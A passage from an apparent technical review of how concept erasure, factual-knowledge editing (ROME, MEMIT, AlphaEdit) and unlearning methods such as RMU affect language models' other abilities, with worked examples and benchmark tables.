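| Woman, nurse | 40 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| Woman, surgeon | 10 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| Man, nurse | 10 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| Man, surgeon | 40 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

Women average 0.6 on the profession number and men average −0.6, so setting the gender number to zero would not erase gender. LEACE also subtracts 0.6 times the gender number from the profession number. This brings the women's and men's averages to zero, but it shrinks the average gap between nurses and surgeons from 2 to 1.28. If a later layer classifies any CV with a profession number above 0.5 as a nurse's, it now misses all 40 women who are nurses.

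LEACE also guarantees only that a linear classifier can't get a lower standard (convex) training loss by using the edited profession number than by ignoring it. In this data, a cut at zero on that number still sorts 80 of the 100 CVs correctly by gender.

Erasing a concept removes more of a useful feature when the two are more strongly correlated. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a language in which the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals its grammatical number, so erasing all information about number also erases which verb it is. In the paper's experiments on English, erasing number with LEACE left most of the other information intact.

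Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to the LEACE problem. Their method, SPLICE, has to erase the concept and keep the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label exactly as it was. In the CV example, that means dividing the corrected profession numbers by 0.64, which restores the average gap to 2. The women who are nurses move from 0.4 to 0.625, and the later layer recognises them again. (SPLICE also gives each CV a new gender number, but the averages for women and men stay equal.)

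SPLICE recovers no lost information here, since it only rescales what LEACE left. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all methods that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone trains a new linear classifier without regularisation after the erasure. The choice of method matters when the rest of the network stays frozen, as it does in an edited language model. SPLICE also needs labels for the ability it should protect, so it can't protect abilities that nobody identified beforehand.

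The same limits apply beyond linear methods. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in controlled settings, existing methods either leaked significant information about the concept or lost all the useful information in the original representations.

### How much of the harm is needless?

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared the three methods on BERT. They erased dependency relations (such as which word is the subject of which verb), fine-grained parts of speech or coarse ones, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.12%, partly because it could see the word it was predicting.

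| Concept erased | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

INLP almost destroyed word prediction in two of the three cases, but removing random directions did even more harm. To erase fine-grained parts of speech, INLP used 765 projections, and removing that many independent directions from 768 dimensions would leave only three. A score near zero is therefore not evidence about whether BERT needs parts of speech. LEACE used 45 directions for the same concept. Removing 45 random directions caused almost no loss, so the 23-point loss after LEACE depends on which directions it removed.

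The researchers then gave the erased labels back to the model. If an erasure had removed only the concept, this should have restored the model's accuracy. Accuracy returned to about 97% after LEACE or mean projection. After INLP it reached only 87% for dependency relations and 92% for fine parts of speech, so INLP had also removed other information that the model needed.

The losses also varied by part of speech. When LEACE erased coarse parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped from 88% to 21%, but accuracy on nouns and verbs did not fall. INLP lowered accuracy by 16 points on nouns and 10 points on verbs. Where a determiner belongs depends largely on grammar, while the choice of noun depends more on meaning, so a clean erasure of grammar should produce roughly the pattern seen with LEACE.

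### Part of speech in larger models

Applying INLP at several layers of a transformer does so much damage that the output becomes gibberish. LEACE does little enough damage to be used at every layer. In a procedure they call concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the edited activations on, fit it again to the activations that reach the second layer, and continue to the last.

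They used it to erase part of speech from seven language models. The table gives the models' prediction error on ordinary text in bits per byte, a measure closely related to perplexity. Each extra bit per byte halves the probability the model gives the correct next byte, on average. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The last column shows the score from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

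| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

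Random erasure did almost no harm, while LEACE left three of the four Pythia models predicting text worse than a baseline that uses frequency alone. Some of this loss comes directly from erasing part-of-speech information, because a model that can't predict whether a noun or a verb should come next will predict text badly even if everything else in it still works.

The gap between LEACE and SAL is easier to interpret because both methods remove all linear information about part of speech. The additional 1.51 bits that LLaMA 7B lost under SAL must therefore be damage that the erasure didn't require. Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone who had used SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

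Part of speech is a broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues wanted tests on narrower ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase concepts such as negation from BERT and checked on five tasks whether the effects were specific to the erased concept. Eight of the 11 checks succeeded. In one of the three failures, BERT had to fill in "not" or "never" in template sentences, and the paper attributes the failure to the task being too easy for BERT.

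### Syntax goes, vocabulary stays

A good control task for an erasure shouldn't need the erased concept. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, chose word-for-word translation as the control for erasing syntax. They trained one small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese, and another to convert English into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested whether the models could handle such a phrase attached to an indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

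The translation model got 99.9% of ordinary test sentences right but only 47.0% of the new kind. Kumon and Yanaka switched off some of its weights and found a subnetwork that got 91.4% of the new sentences right. They then used concept scrubbing to erase either constituency (where phrases begin and end) or dependency relations. The subnetworks' accuracy on the new sentences fell almost to zero in three of the four combinations of task and concept, but not when dependency relations were erased from the translation model.

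Word-for-word translation barely changed. The full model's score fell from 90.1% to 88.8% when constituency was erased and to 90.0% when dependency relations were erased. The largest drop in any version of the model was 6.8 points, in a subnetwork for a different sentence pattern, where scores varied by several points between training runs. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that LEACE mostly preserves information unrelated to syntax.

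The control is weaker than it looks, though, because a linear classifier did the word-for-word translation instead of the translation model itself. The classifier read from the last layer of the encoder (the half of the model that processes the English sentence). If the researchers trained it after the erasure, it could adapt to distortions that the model's frozen layers could not, which is the difference Holstege and colleagues describe. The result shows that the words were still in the activations, but the rest of the model may have had more trouble using them.

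Erasing a concept can also improve accuracy. In one subnetwork that had to attach phrases to subjects, removing the constituency information about direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially on logical formulas. The subnetwork had apparently learned too strongly to attach such phrases to direct objects.

### The first token

Removing one direction sounds much safer than removing 45, but researchers often do it at every token and in many layers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found that most of the harm to fluency can come from a single token. The target was a model's tendency to let its answer to one yes/no question affect its answer to a different one. For example, having said that chess is a sport may change what the model says about whether chess is mainly a hobby. One direction carries most of this effect. Armstrong replaced each activation's component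 along it with the average for ordinary text:

h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

Here u is the unit-length direction and m is the average component along it. Setting the component to its average rather than to zero should keep activations closer to their usual range.

Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but in Gemma-2-27B it rose to 15.4 times its normal value. Armstrong then repeated the edit but left the first token of the text unchanged.

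| Model | Perplexity ratio, all tokens | MMLU change, all tokens | Perplexity ratio, first token spared | MMLU change, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.40 | −23.2 | 1.101 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.86 | −1.3 | 1.003 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.81 | −0.3 | 1.002 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.44 | −1.5 | 1.013 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.15 | −0.8 | 1.003 | +1.3 |

When the edit skipped the first token, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and the edit still removed at least 86% of the target effect in every model. Skipping that token probably helps because it serves as an "attention sink" in many models. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is useful to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and in these models it goes to the first token. That token also often has a few unusually large activations that act as fixed settings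 for the rest of the network, so an edit that disturbs them can affect every later token.

This doesn't explain why perplexity rose far more in some models than in others. How far the edit moved the first token didn't predict the rise at all. The best predictor was how closely the removed direction matched the main direction in which activations for ordinary text vary (a rank correlation of 0.73). Weakening the edit or applying it to fewer layers didn't solve the problem, since the best such setting still multiplied Gemma-2-27B's perplexity by 3.9.

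Nothing that Armstrong measured predicted the change in MMLU. There may have been little change to predict, since each run used only 200 questions and the largest drop with the first token left unedited was 3.5 points, or seven questions. Editing every token, including the first, raised Qwen3-32B's perplexity by 81% but left its MMLU score almost unchanged, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed severe damage to the model's ability to predict text.

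Perplexity and MMLU did not detect another kind of damage. When the edit skipped the first token, Qwen3-1.7B scored nearly normally on both, but 40% of its answers to yes/no questions asked with no earlier answer in the conversation changed from yes to no or from no to yes. The erased direction evidently carried part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the influence of earlier answers.

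### Small losses on exams, larger ones on long problems

Removing a single direction can lower accuracy on questions that require reasoning. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. Liu tried to correct these errors by removing a direction associated with them at layer 16, but accuracy on the 1,273 questions fell by 3.6 points. Removing each of ten random directions instead raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the loss was probably specific to the error-associated direction.

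The net figure understates how many answers changed. The edit turned 177 right answers wrong and 131 wrong answers right, which together make up almost a quarter of the questions, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. By Liu's measure, 88% of the removed direction coincided with a general direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning, so it isn't surprising that removing it affected right answers as well as wrong ones.

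Liu's abstract attributes the loss to LEACE, but the experiment used the simpler mean-difference projection. The result shows the risk of removing an average difference without adjusting for correlated features. A version with partial whitening lost 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Liu did not test full LEACE, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have done the same harm.

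Results for refusal-related directions differ more sharply. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) reports that MMLU scores stayed within 2.1% of base in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whether the direction was refusal-related or random. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports larger losses in four reasoning models. Their scores on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult mixed reasoning) typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, with two exceptions.

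The choice of models can't fully account for this contrast. Both groups of models include Qwen3-8B, and at least one of its three reasoning scores must have fallen, because only two of the 12 results were exceptions. The tests probably matter too, since one wrong step can make an AIME or GSM8K answer wrong. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, which makes its scores noisy, and the two groups of researchers removed different directions. Running MMLU and AIME on the same edited model would show how much of the difference comes from the test.

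## What do edits to stored facts do to other abilities?

Rewriting a fact changes the model's weights, so its side effects persist, unlike those of steering. The damage from one edit is usually too small to measure. After dozens or hundreds of edits with the early methods, a model may be unable to write a sentence.

### Writing a new fact into an MLP

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron activations that enters the matrix, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, their method, ROME, takes three steps:

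1. It computes a key k\* by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over about 50 texts, each with a different random opening.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A penalty discourages values that change what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible in total.

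The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys already in the store. The full set of keys is unknown, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that writes many facts at once, spread over several layers (six in the model GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT allows a small error on the new facts if that reduces the error on old ones.

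### How one edit reaches other keys

Multiplying ROME's formula by some other key k gives the side effect of the edit:

W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The bracket is the full change intended at k\*, and the fraction is the share of that change applied to a key k. The share is 1 at k\*. For other keys, it is proportional to k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is zero only if k and k\* are at right angles after whitening, the rescaling that LEACE also uses.

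Suppose keys have two coordinates, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the edited fact has the key k\* = (2, 1). An unrelated fact has the key k = (2, −0.9). Both keys have a large first coordinate, as most keys in this store do, so their dot product is high, at 3.1. Without C, the unrelated fact would receive 3.1/5, or 62%, of the edit. With C, k\*ᵀC⁻¹k is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 1 + 1 = 2, so the share is 5%.

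If the intended change is about as large as the layer's normal output, this one edit shifts the unrelated output by 5% of its size, which later layers can probably tolerate. If the side effects of a hundred similar edits point in unrelated directions, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits and reaches 50%, but it reaches 500% if they all point the same way.

The total change from real edits grows even faster once there are enough of them. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) edited Llama-2 7B one fact at a time, summed the changes to a weight matrix, and measured the sum's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the summed change can stretch any input.

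| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.25 | 7.46 |
| 50 | 11.38 | 15.63 |
| 100 | 15.62 | 23.39 |
| 200 | 57.61 | 935 |

Between 10 and 100 edits, the figure for MEMIT grew by a factor of 3.1, close to the square root of 10. Between 100 and 200 edits, it grew by a factor of 40, although edits of constant size could at most have doubled it. The later edits must therefore have been much larger than the early ones, probably because each new edit is computed from a model that earlier edits have already damaged, so a larger change is needed to produce the target answer.

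Writing the facts all at once avoids this feedback. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 sequential ROME edits, it was 0.9%. The choice of method explains only part of that gap, because MEMIT also does damage when it writes one fact at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that sequential MEMIT edits to GPT-J steadily changed neighbouring facts, though the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

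### The first reports of collapse

In early 2024, several groups began running ordinary benchmarks on edited models. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested ROME, MEMIT, KN and MEND on GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. KN alters individual neurons that it links to a fact, and MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes. The eight test tasks were arithmetic word problems, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), questions with and without a source passage, dialogue, summarisation, finding names in text, and judging sentiment.

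Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated, and a single KN edit brought all eight scores close to zero. That is far below chance on tasks like sentiment analysis, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. We therefore can't tell from these near-zero scores which ability failed first.

A single ROME edit can do the same. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made thousands of edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. ROME edits caused collapse for 77 facts in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2 7B. In the worst Llama case, HellaSwag accuracy fell from 57.1% to 26.1%, about chance, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68.1% to 0.1%.

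All of these facts came from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements for testing editing methods. In the GPT models, most of the facts' subjects were single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". In Llama, the subjects were usually names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr."

Yang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they found that the weights of a collapsed Llama model had changed far more than those of a stable one. ROME's formula can produce such large changes because it divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, and a very small value makes the update very large. For one fact in one layer, MEMIT's formula has the same numerator but divides by 1 + k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which can never be close to zero. MEMIT also multiplies its estimate of C by a large constant, which weakens both the edit and its side effects. A subject at the start of the prompt may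 also produce an unusual key, since the first token often has the extreme activations that caused problems in Armstrong's erasure experiments.

Running every benchmark after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as a warning sign. They made 23 edited versions of each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and found that versions with higher perplexity tended to score lower on benchmarks. The usual locality test, which checks whether answers to a few unrelated questions have changed, was less reliable. One edited GPT-2 XL model got a perfect locality score despite a perplexity of 6,275.

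Li and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET. The models then answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect. Most methods did little harm to Llama-2 7B in the first 20 edits, but 100 ROME edits or 500 MEMIT edits reduced its benchmark scores to about zero.

### Did every ability suffer equally?

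Li and colleagues concluded that editing affects different capabilities to a "roughly equivalent extent", but most of their results could hardly have shown a difference. After 10 edits almost every score is still normal, and after 500 a model usually either can no longer answer or, with the least damaging methods, still scores normally. Only a few rows of their tables show a model with partly reduced scores.

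The next table gives chance-corrected retention for those rows, except in the BBH column, which shows plain retention because BBH mixes question formats with different guessing rates. BBH is a set of difficult problems that Li and colleagues classify under world knowledge, although most of them require reasoning about information in the question.

| Model and edits | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | BBH (plain) |
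|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 50 ROME | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, 50 ROME | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, 50 ROME | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2 7B, 100 MEMIT | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, 100 MEMIT | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B, 100 MEMIT | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B, 10 PMET | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

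Some abilities declined much more than others, but the order was not the same in every row. In Llama-2 7B under MEMIT, arithmetic fell first, from about 190 correct answers to 130 out of 1,319, while MMLU and CommonsenseQA lost much less. Under ROME, the same model kept a larger share of its arithmetic score than of its MMLU or CommonsenseQA score. Ten PMET edits removed almost two thirds of Mistral's commonsense score and left its other three scores intact, and ten more edits took all four to zero. That commonsense result comes from one run and may be an error, so it needs to be repeated.

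BBH looks the most robust in five of the seven rows, but some of that comes from guessing. If guessing alone earned 25%, correcting for it would lower retention in the first row from 0.71 to 0.22, below that for GSM8K. The model also had to write out its answers in all four tests, so missing answers may account for some of the losses. The table leaves out the ROME results for Llama-2 7B Chat because they nearly duplicate those of the base model and may be a recording error.

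The score tables omit TriviaQA, so this comparison doesn't cover closed-book recall. Yang and colleagues tested that ability with Natural Questions. They edited 107 ordinary CounterFact facts into Llama-2 7B one after another, which damaged the model but left it working.

| Test | Unedited | After MEMIT | Retention, MEMIT | Retention, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (closed-book recall) | 18.6% | 1.2% | 0.06 | 0.93 |
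| MMLU, four subjects | 36.9% | 28.3% | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answers from a passage) | 20.4% | 6.9% | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 57.1% | 47.5% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.1% | 49.2% | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| PIQA (physical commonsense) | 78.5% | 70.7% | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Retention is again corrected for chance. After MEMIT edits, the model lost almost all closed-book recall but kept about 70% of its commonsense ability. This is the clearest example in the early studies of one ability failing before another. ROME edits did little damage to any ability, but their two largest losses were on the same two question-answering tests that require a written answer.

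The test format may partly explain the difference, since HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice, whereas an answer to Natural Questions has to match a reference exactly. Lost facts can't fully explain the declines, because the score on SQuAD 2.0 fell by two thirds even though that test supplies the source passage. But MMLU is also multiple-choice, and its score fell much further than HellaSwag's, as one would expect if knowledge suffered most. The unedited model scored only 12 points above chance on MMLU, however, so retention there is uncertain.

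After 107 MEMIT edits with the facts that had caused single-edit collapse, all six scores were at or near the level of guessing, so no order of loss was visible. The perplexity check would not have caught the earlier loss of recall, because perplexity had risen only from 37 to 100 after the 107 ordinary edits, far below the threshold of 1,000.

The early studies also disagree about whether larger models withstand editing better. Li and colleagues found that they do, but they compared Pythia models, all of which score close to chance on MMLU and below 5% on GSM8K before any edit. Ma and colleagues found the reverse. After 300 MEMIT edits, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL was largely unchanged, while Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B scored close to zero. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of size itself, because a model that scores poorly before editing has little room to get worse.

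### Making each edit smaller

Gu and colleagues attributed the damage to edits that change the weights too much. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their value; after 15 edits, 73% had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of entries in each update with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. Models edited with RECT recalled more than 94% as many of the new facts as models edited without it, and did better on summarisation and question answering. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and the researchers did not know whether RECT would keep working over longer runs of edits.

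PRUNE, from Ma and colleagues, works on the sum of all the updates. Their theory concerns the condition number of the edited matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A higher condition number raises the upper limit on how far an edit can disturb the stored pairs. During sequential editing the largest singular value grows and the smallest hardly moves, so PRUNE shrinks any singular value of the summed update that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, σ:

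new value = σ + log(old value / σ)

The base of the logarithm is adjustable. With base 2 and σ = 8, a singular value of 64 becomes 8 + 3 = 11. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-2 7B, the model with PRUNE scored close to the unedited one, while without it the scores were near zero. (Li and colleagues found the same model mostly intact after 100 MEMIT edits with another set of facts, so the point of collapse depends heavily on the set-up.)

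Tests of PRUNE also give indirect evidence about which abilities break first. Ma and colleagues used ROME to change definitions of concepts, which harms a model faster than changing facts. After 20 such edits to Llama-2 7B, closed-book recall was 6.5% without PRUNE and 23.4% with it, while arithmetic was 75.1% without it and 89.4% with it. Recall again appears much more fragile, but the arithmetic scores are hard to trust because Li and colleagues measured only 14.4% on GSM8K for the unedited model.

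### Protecting a list of keys

RECT and PRUNE limit the size of the change, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts its direction. The method collects reference keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, makes them the columns of a matrix K₀, and builds a projection P that removes every direction those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. It then adds ΔP to the weights instead of the ordinary update Δ.

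To see what this protects, split any key k into a part that is a combination of reference keys, k_in, and a part at right angles to all of them, k_out. P turns k_in into zero and leaves k_out as it was, so

(W + ΔP)k = Wk + Δk_out

The output is sure to stay the same only if k_out is zero, that is, if k is one of the reference keys or a combination of them. For example, suppose keys have three coordinates and the reference keys use only the first two. An edit for k\* = (1, 1, 1) must then make its whole change through the third coordinate. The key (3, 1, 0) is unaffected, but the key (2, 1, 0.5) receives half of the edit. Reference keys taken from Wikipedia facts may cover the keys for other encyclopedic facts quite well, but the keys a model computes halfway through a sum or a piece of code could easily have a part that the reference keys don't cover.

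In practice, the protection is only approximate, even for the reference keys. An MLP in Llama-3 8B has about 14,000 neurons, so 100,000 keys will have at least a small component along nearly every direction, and a strict projection would leave almost no directions available for the edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how large the reference keys' components along it are, is below 0.01.

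AlphaEdit is still a large improvement over MEMIT. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B, it had stored 98.9% of the new facts, against 65.7% for MEMIT. But specificity, the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged, fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got a similar 69.0% for AlphaEdit. A neighbouring fact has a subject similar to the edited one, so its key is probably similar too, and much of the edit can affect it. Specificity did not fall on a question-answering set whose test questions are unrelated to the edits.

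### After thousands of edits

The early methods still collapse in newer tests. *MetaKE* (2026) reports that after 3,000 edits to Llama-3, scores with MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE fell sharply, reaching almost zero on several tasks, while scores with AlphaEdit stayed much more stable. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), existing methods had degraded substantially by 1,000 edits. The usual scoring also overstated how well the edits worked when the model had to write its answers freely.

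The limit of a few dozen edits no longer applies to the best methods, but AlphaEdit still has a limit. Suresh and Hariharan used it to make 10,000 edits and tested the model after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Some decline is to be expected, because the free directions are finite in number and AlphaEdit only discourages new edits from disturbing earlier ones. Its advantage also carried over unevenly to newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

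Edit counts from different studies are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues changed the weights once for every fact. The AlphaEdit and *MetaKE* experiments wrote 100 facts at a time, so 3,000 edits meant 30 changes to the weights. Batching can't explain all of AlphaEdit's advantage, because MEMIT collapsed on the same schedule.

Other new methods also largely preserve general abilities after thousands of edits. With *HiEdit* (2026), scores on most general tasks were close to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits, and performance remained strong at 20,000. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a separate memory of short word sequences instead of the MLP. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six tasks. The largest loss was on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

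These long runs give little evidence about which ability breaks first, because they mostly use the same narrow set of tests. *MetaKE*, for example, measures sentiment, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability, two kinds of entailment, and MMLU. None of these is a test of arithmetic, commonsense or closed-book recall, the abilities that differed most clearly in the 2024 results. Scores on all six could stay flat while recall drops sharply, since Llama-2 lost nearly all of its score on Natural Questions while its other abilities were still partly intact.

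Suresh and Hariharan added a commonsense test, HellaSwag, along with BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones. Large numbers of AlphaEdit edits lowered performance on all three in models that had started with reasonable scores, so commonsense reasoning does eventually suffer, even with null-space protection. Without GSM8K or Natural Questions scores from the same models, however, we can't tell whether arithmetic or recall had already declined.

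## What does unlearning damage outside its target?

To remove a whole subject, an unlearning edit has to affect knowledge of that subject beyond the forget set, and it may also affect knowledge of other subjects. How far the effect spreads depends considerably on the method.

### Making the forget text less probable

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Training normally moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a text, and gradient ascent moves them in the direction that raises it. With g_f for the gradient of the loss on the forget set, g_e for the gradient of the loss on some other text, and η for the step size, one step changes the loss on the other text by approximately

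η (g_f · g_e)

Suppose an unlearning step raises the forget loss by 1, which multiplies perplexity on the forget text by 2.7. If another text has a gradient of the same length and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.3, its loss rises by 0.3 and its perplexity by 35%. Two English passages share grammar, punctuation and common words, so their gradients may well overlap even if their subjects are unrelated.

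Gradient ascent maximises a loss that has no upper limit, so it keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the forget text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes these updates smaller as the text becomes less probable than it was under the original model. UNDIAL, a self-distillation method, trains the model to copy its own predictions with the score of the correct next token lowered, which gives training a definite end point. Gradient difference protects other text more directly by adding a retain loss.

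### Scrambling the activations

RMU leaves the output probabilities out of its loss altogether. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with a loss in two parts:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h′ − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h′ − h‖²

The vector h is the original model's stream vector at one chosen layer, and h′ is the updated model's. The vector u is the fixed random direction, with length one, and c sets the target length of the scrambled activations. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, with the retain loss weighted by α. For Zephyr-7B, the researchers used layer 7 and an α of 1,200, and changed only MLP weights in that layer and the two before it.

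CUT, an earlier version of RMU, pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. The researchers then found that the method worked because it made the activations longer, regardless of their direction. This fits the explanation that steering does damage by rescaling activations. In effect, RMU trains the model to disrupt its own activations, as steering would, whenever the input resembles the forget text.

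RMU's forget set for biology consisted of research papers, and its retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An introductory question about viruses resembles the papers more than it resembles most of Wikipedia, so RMU may disrupt the model's response to it too. The researchers had also collected a retain set of harmless biology papers, which might have reduced this damage, but RMU worked better with Wikitext because retain text close to the target helped the model relearn what it was supposed to lose.

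### Virology and the rest of the exam

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with 3,668 questions in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions test knowledge close to dangerous information but leave out the most sensitive details. Li, Pan and colleagues used RMU to remove the biological and cyber knowledge, but not the chemical knowledge, from three models. The table gives chance-corrected retention.

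| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| WMDP cyber (target) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MMLU virology | 0.03 | below 0 | 0.37 |
| MMLU computer security | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| MMLU college biology | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| MMLU college computer science | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
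| MMLU, all subjects | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In Zephyr and Yi, RMU damaged ordinary virology at least as badly as the hazardous biology it was meant to remove. College biology, which is less closely related to the target, kept about 90% or more of its score. The subject tests have only 100 to 166 questions each, so chance explains figures such as 1.08, but it can't explain the loss of all virology knowledge in two models.

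The full MMLU score barely reflects these losses. Virology and computer security together make up 266 of about 14,000 questions, so Zephyr's losses in them lower the overall score by less than half a point. The Center for AI Safety's summary page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes MMLU accuracy under CUT as "nearly untouched", which can be true of the average even when the model has lost its ability in one subject.

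Li, Pan and colleagues also tried three other targets on Zephyr, each with a neighbouring subject that should have survived.
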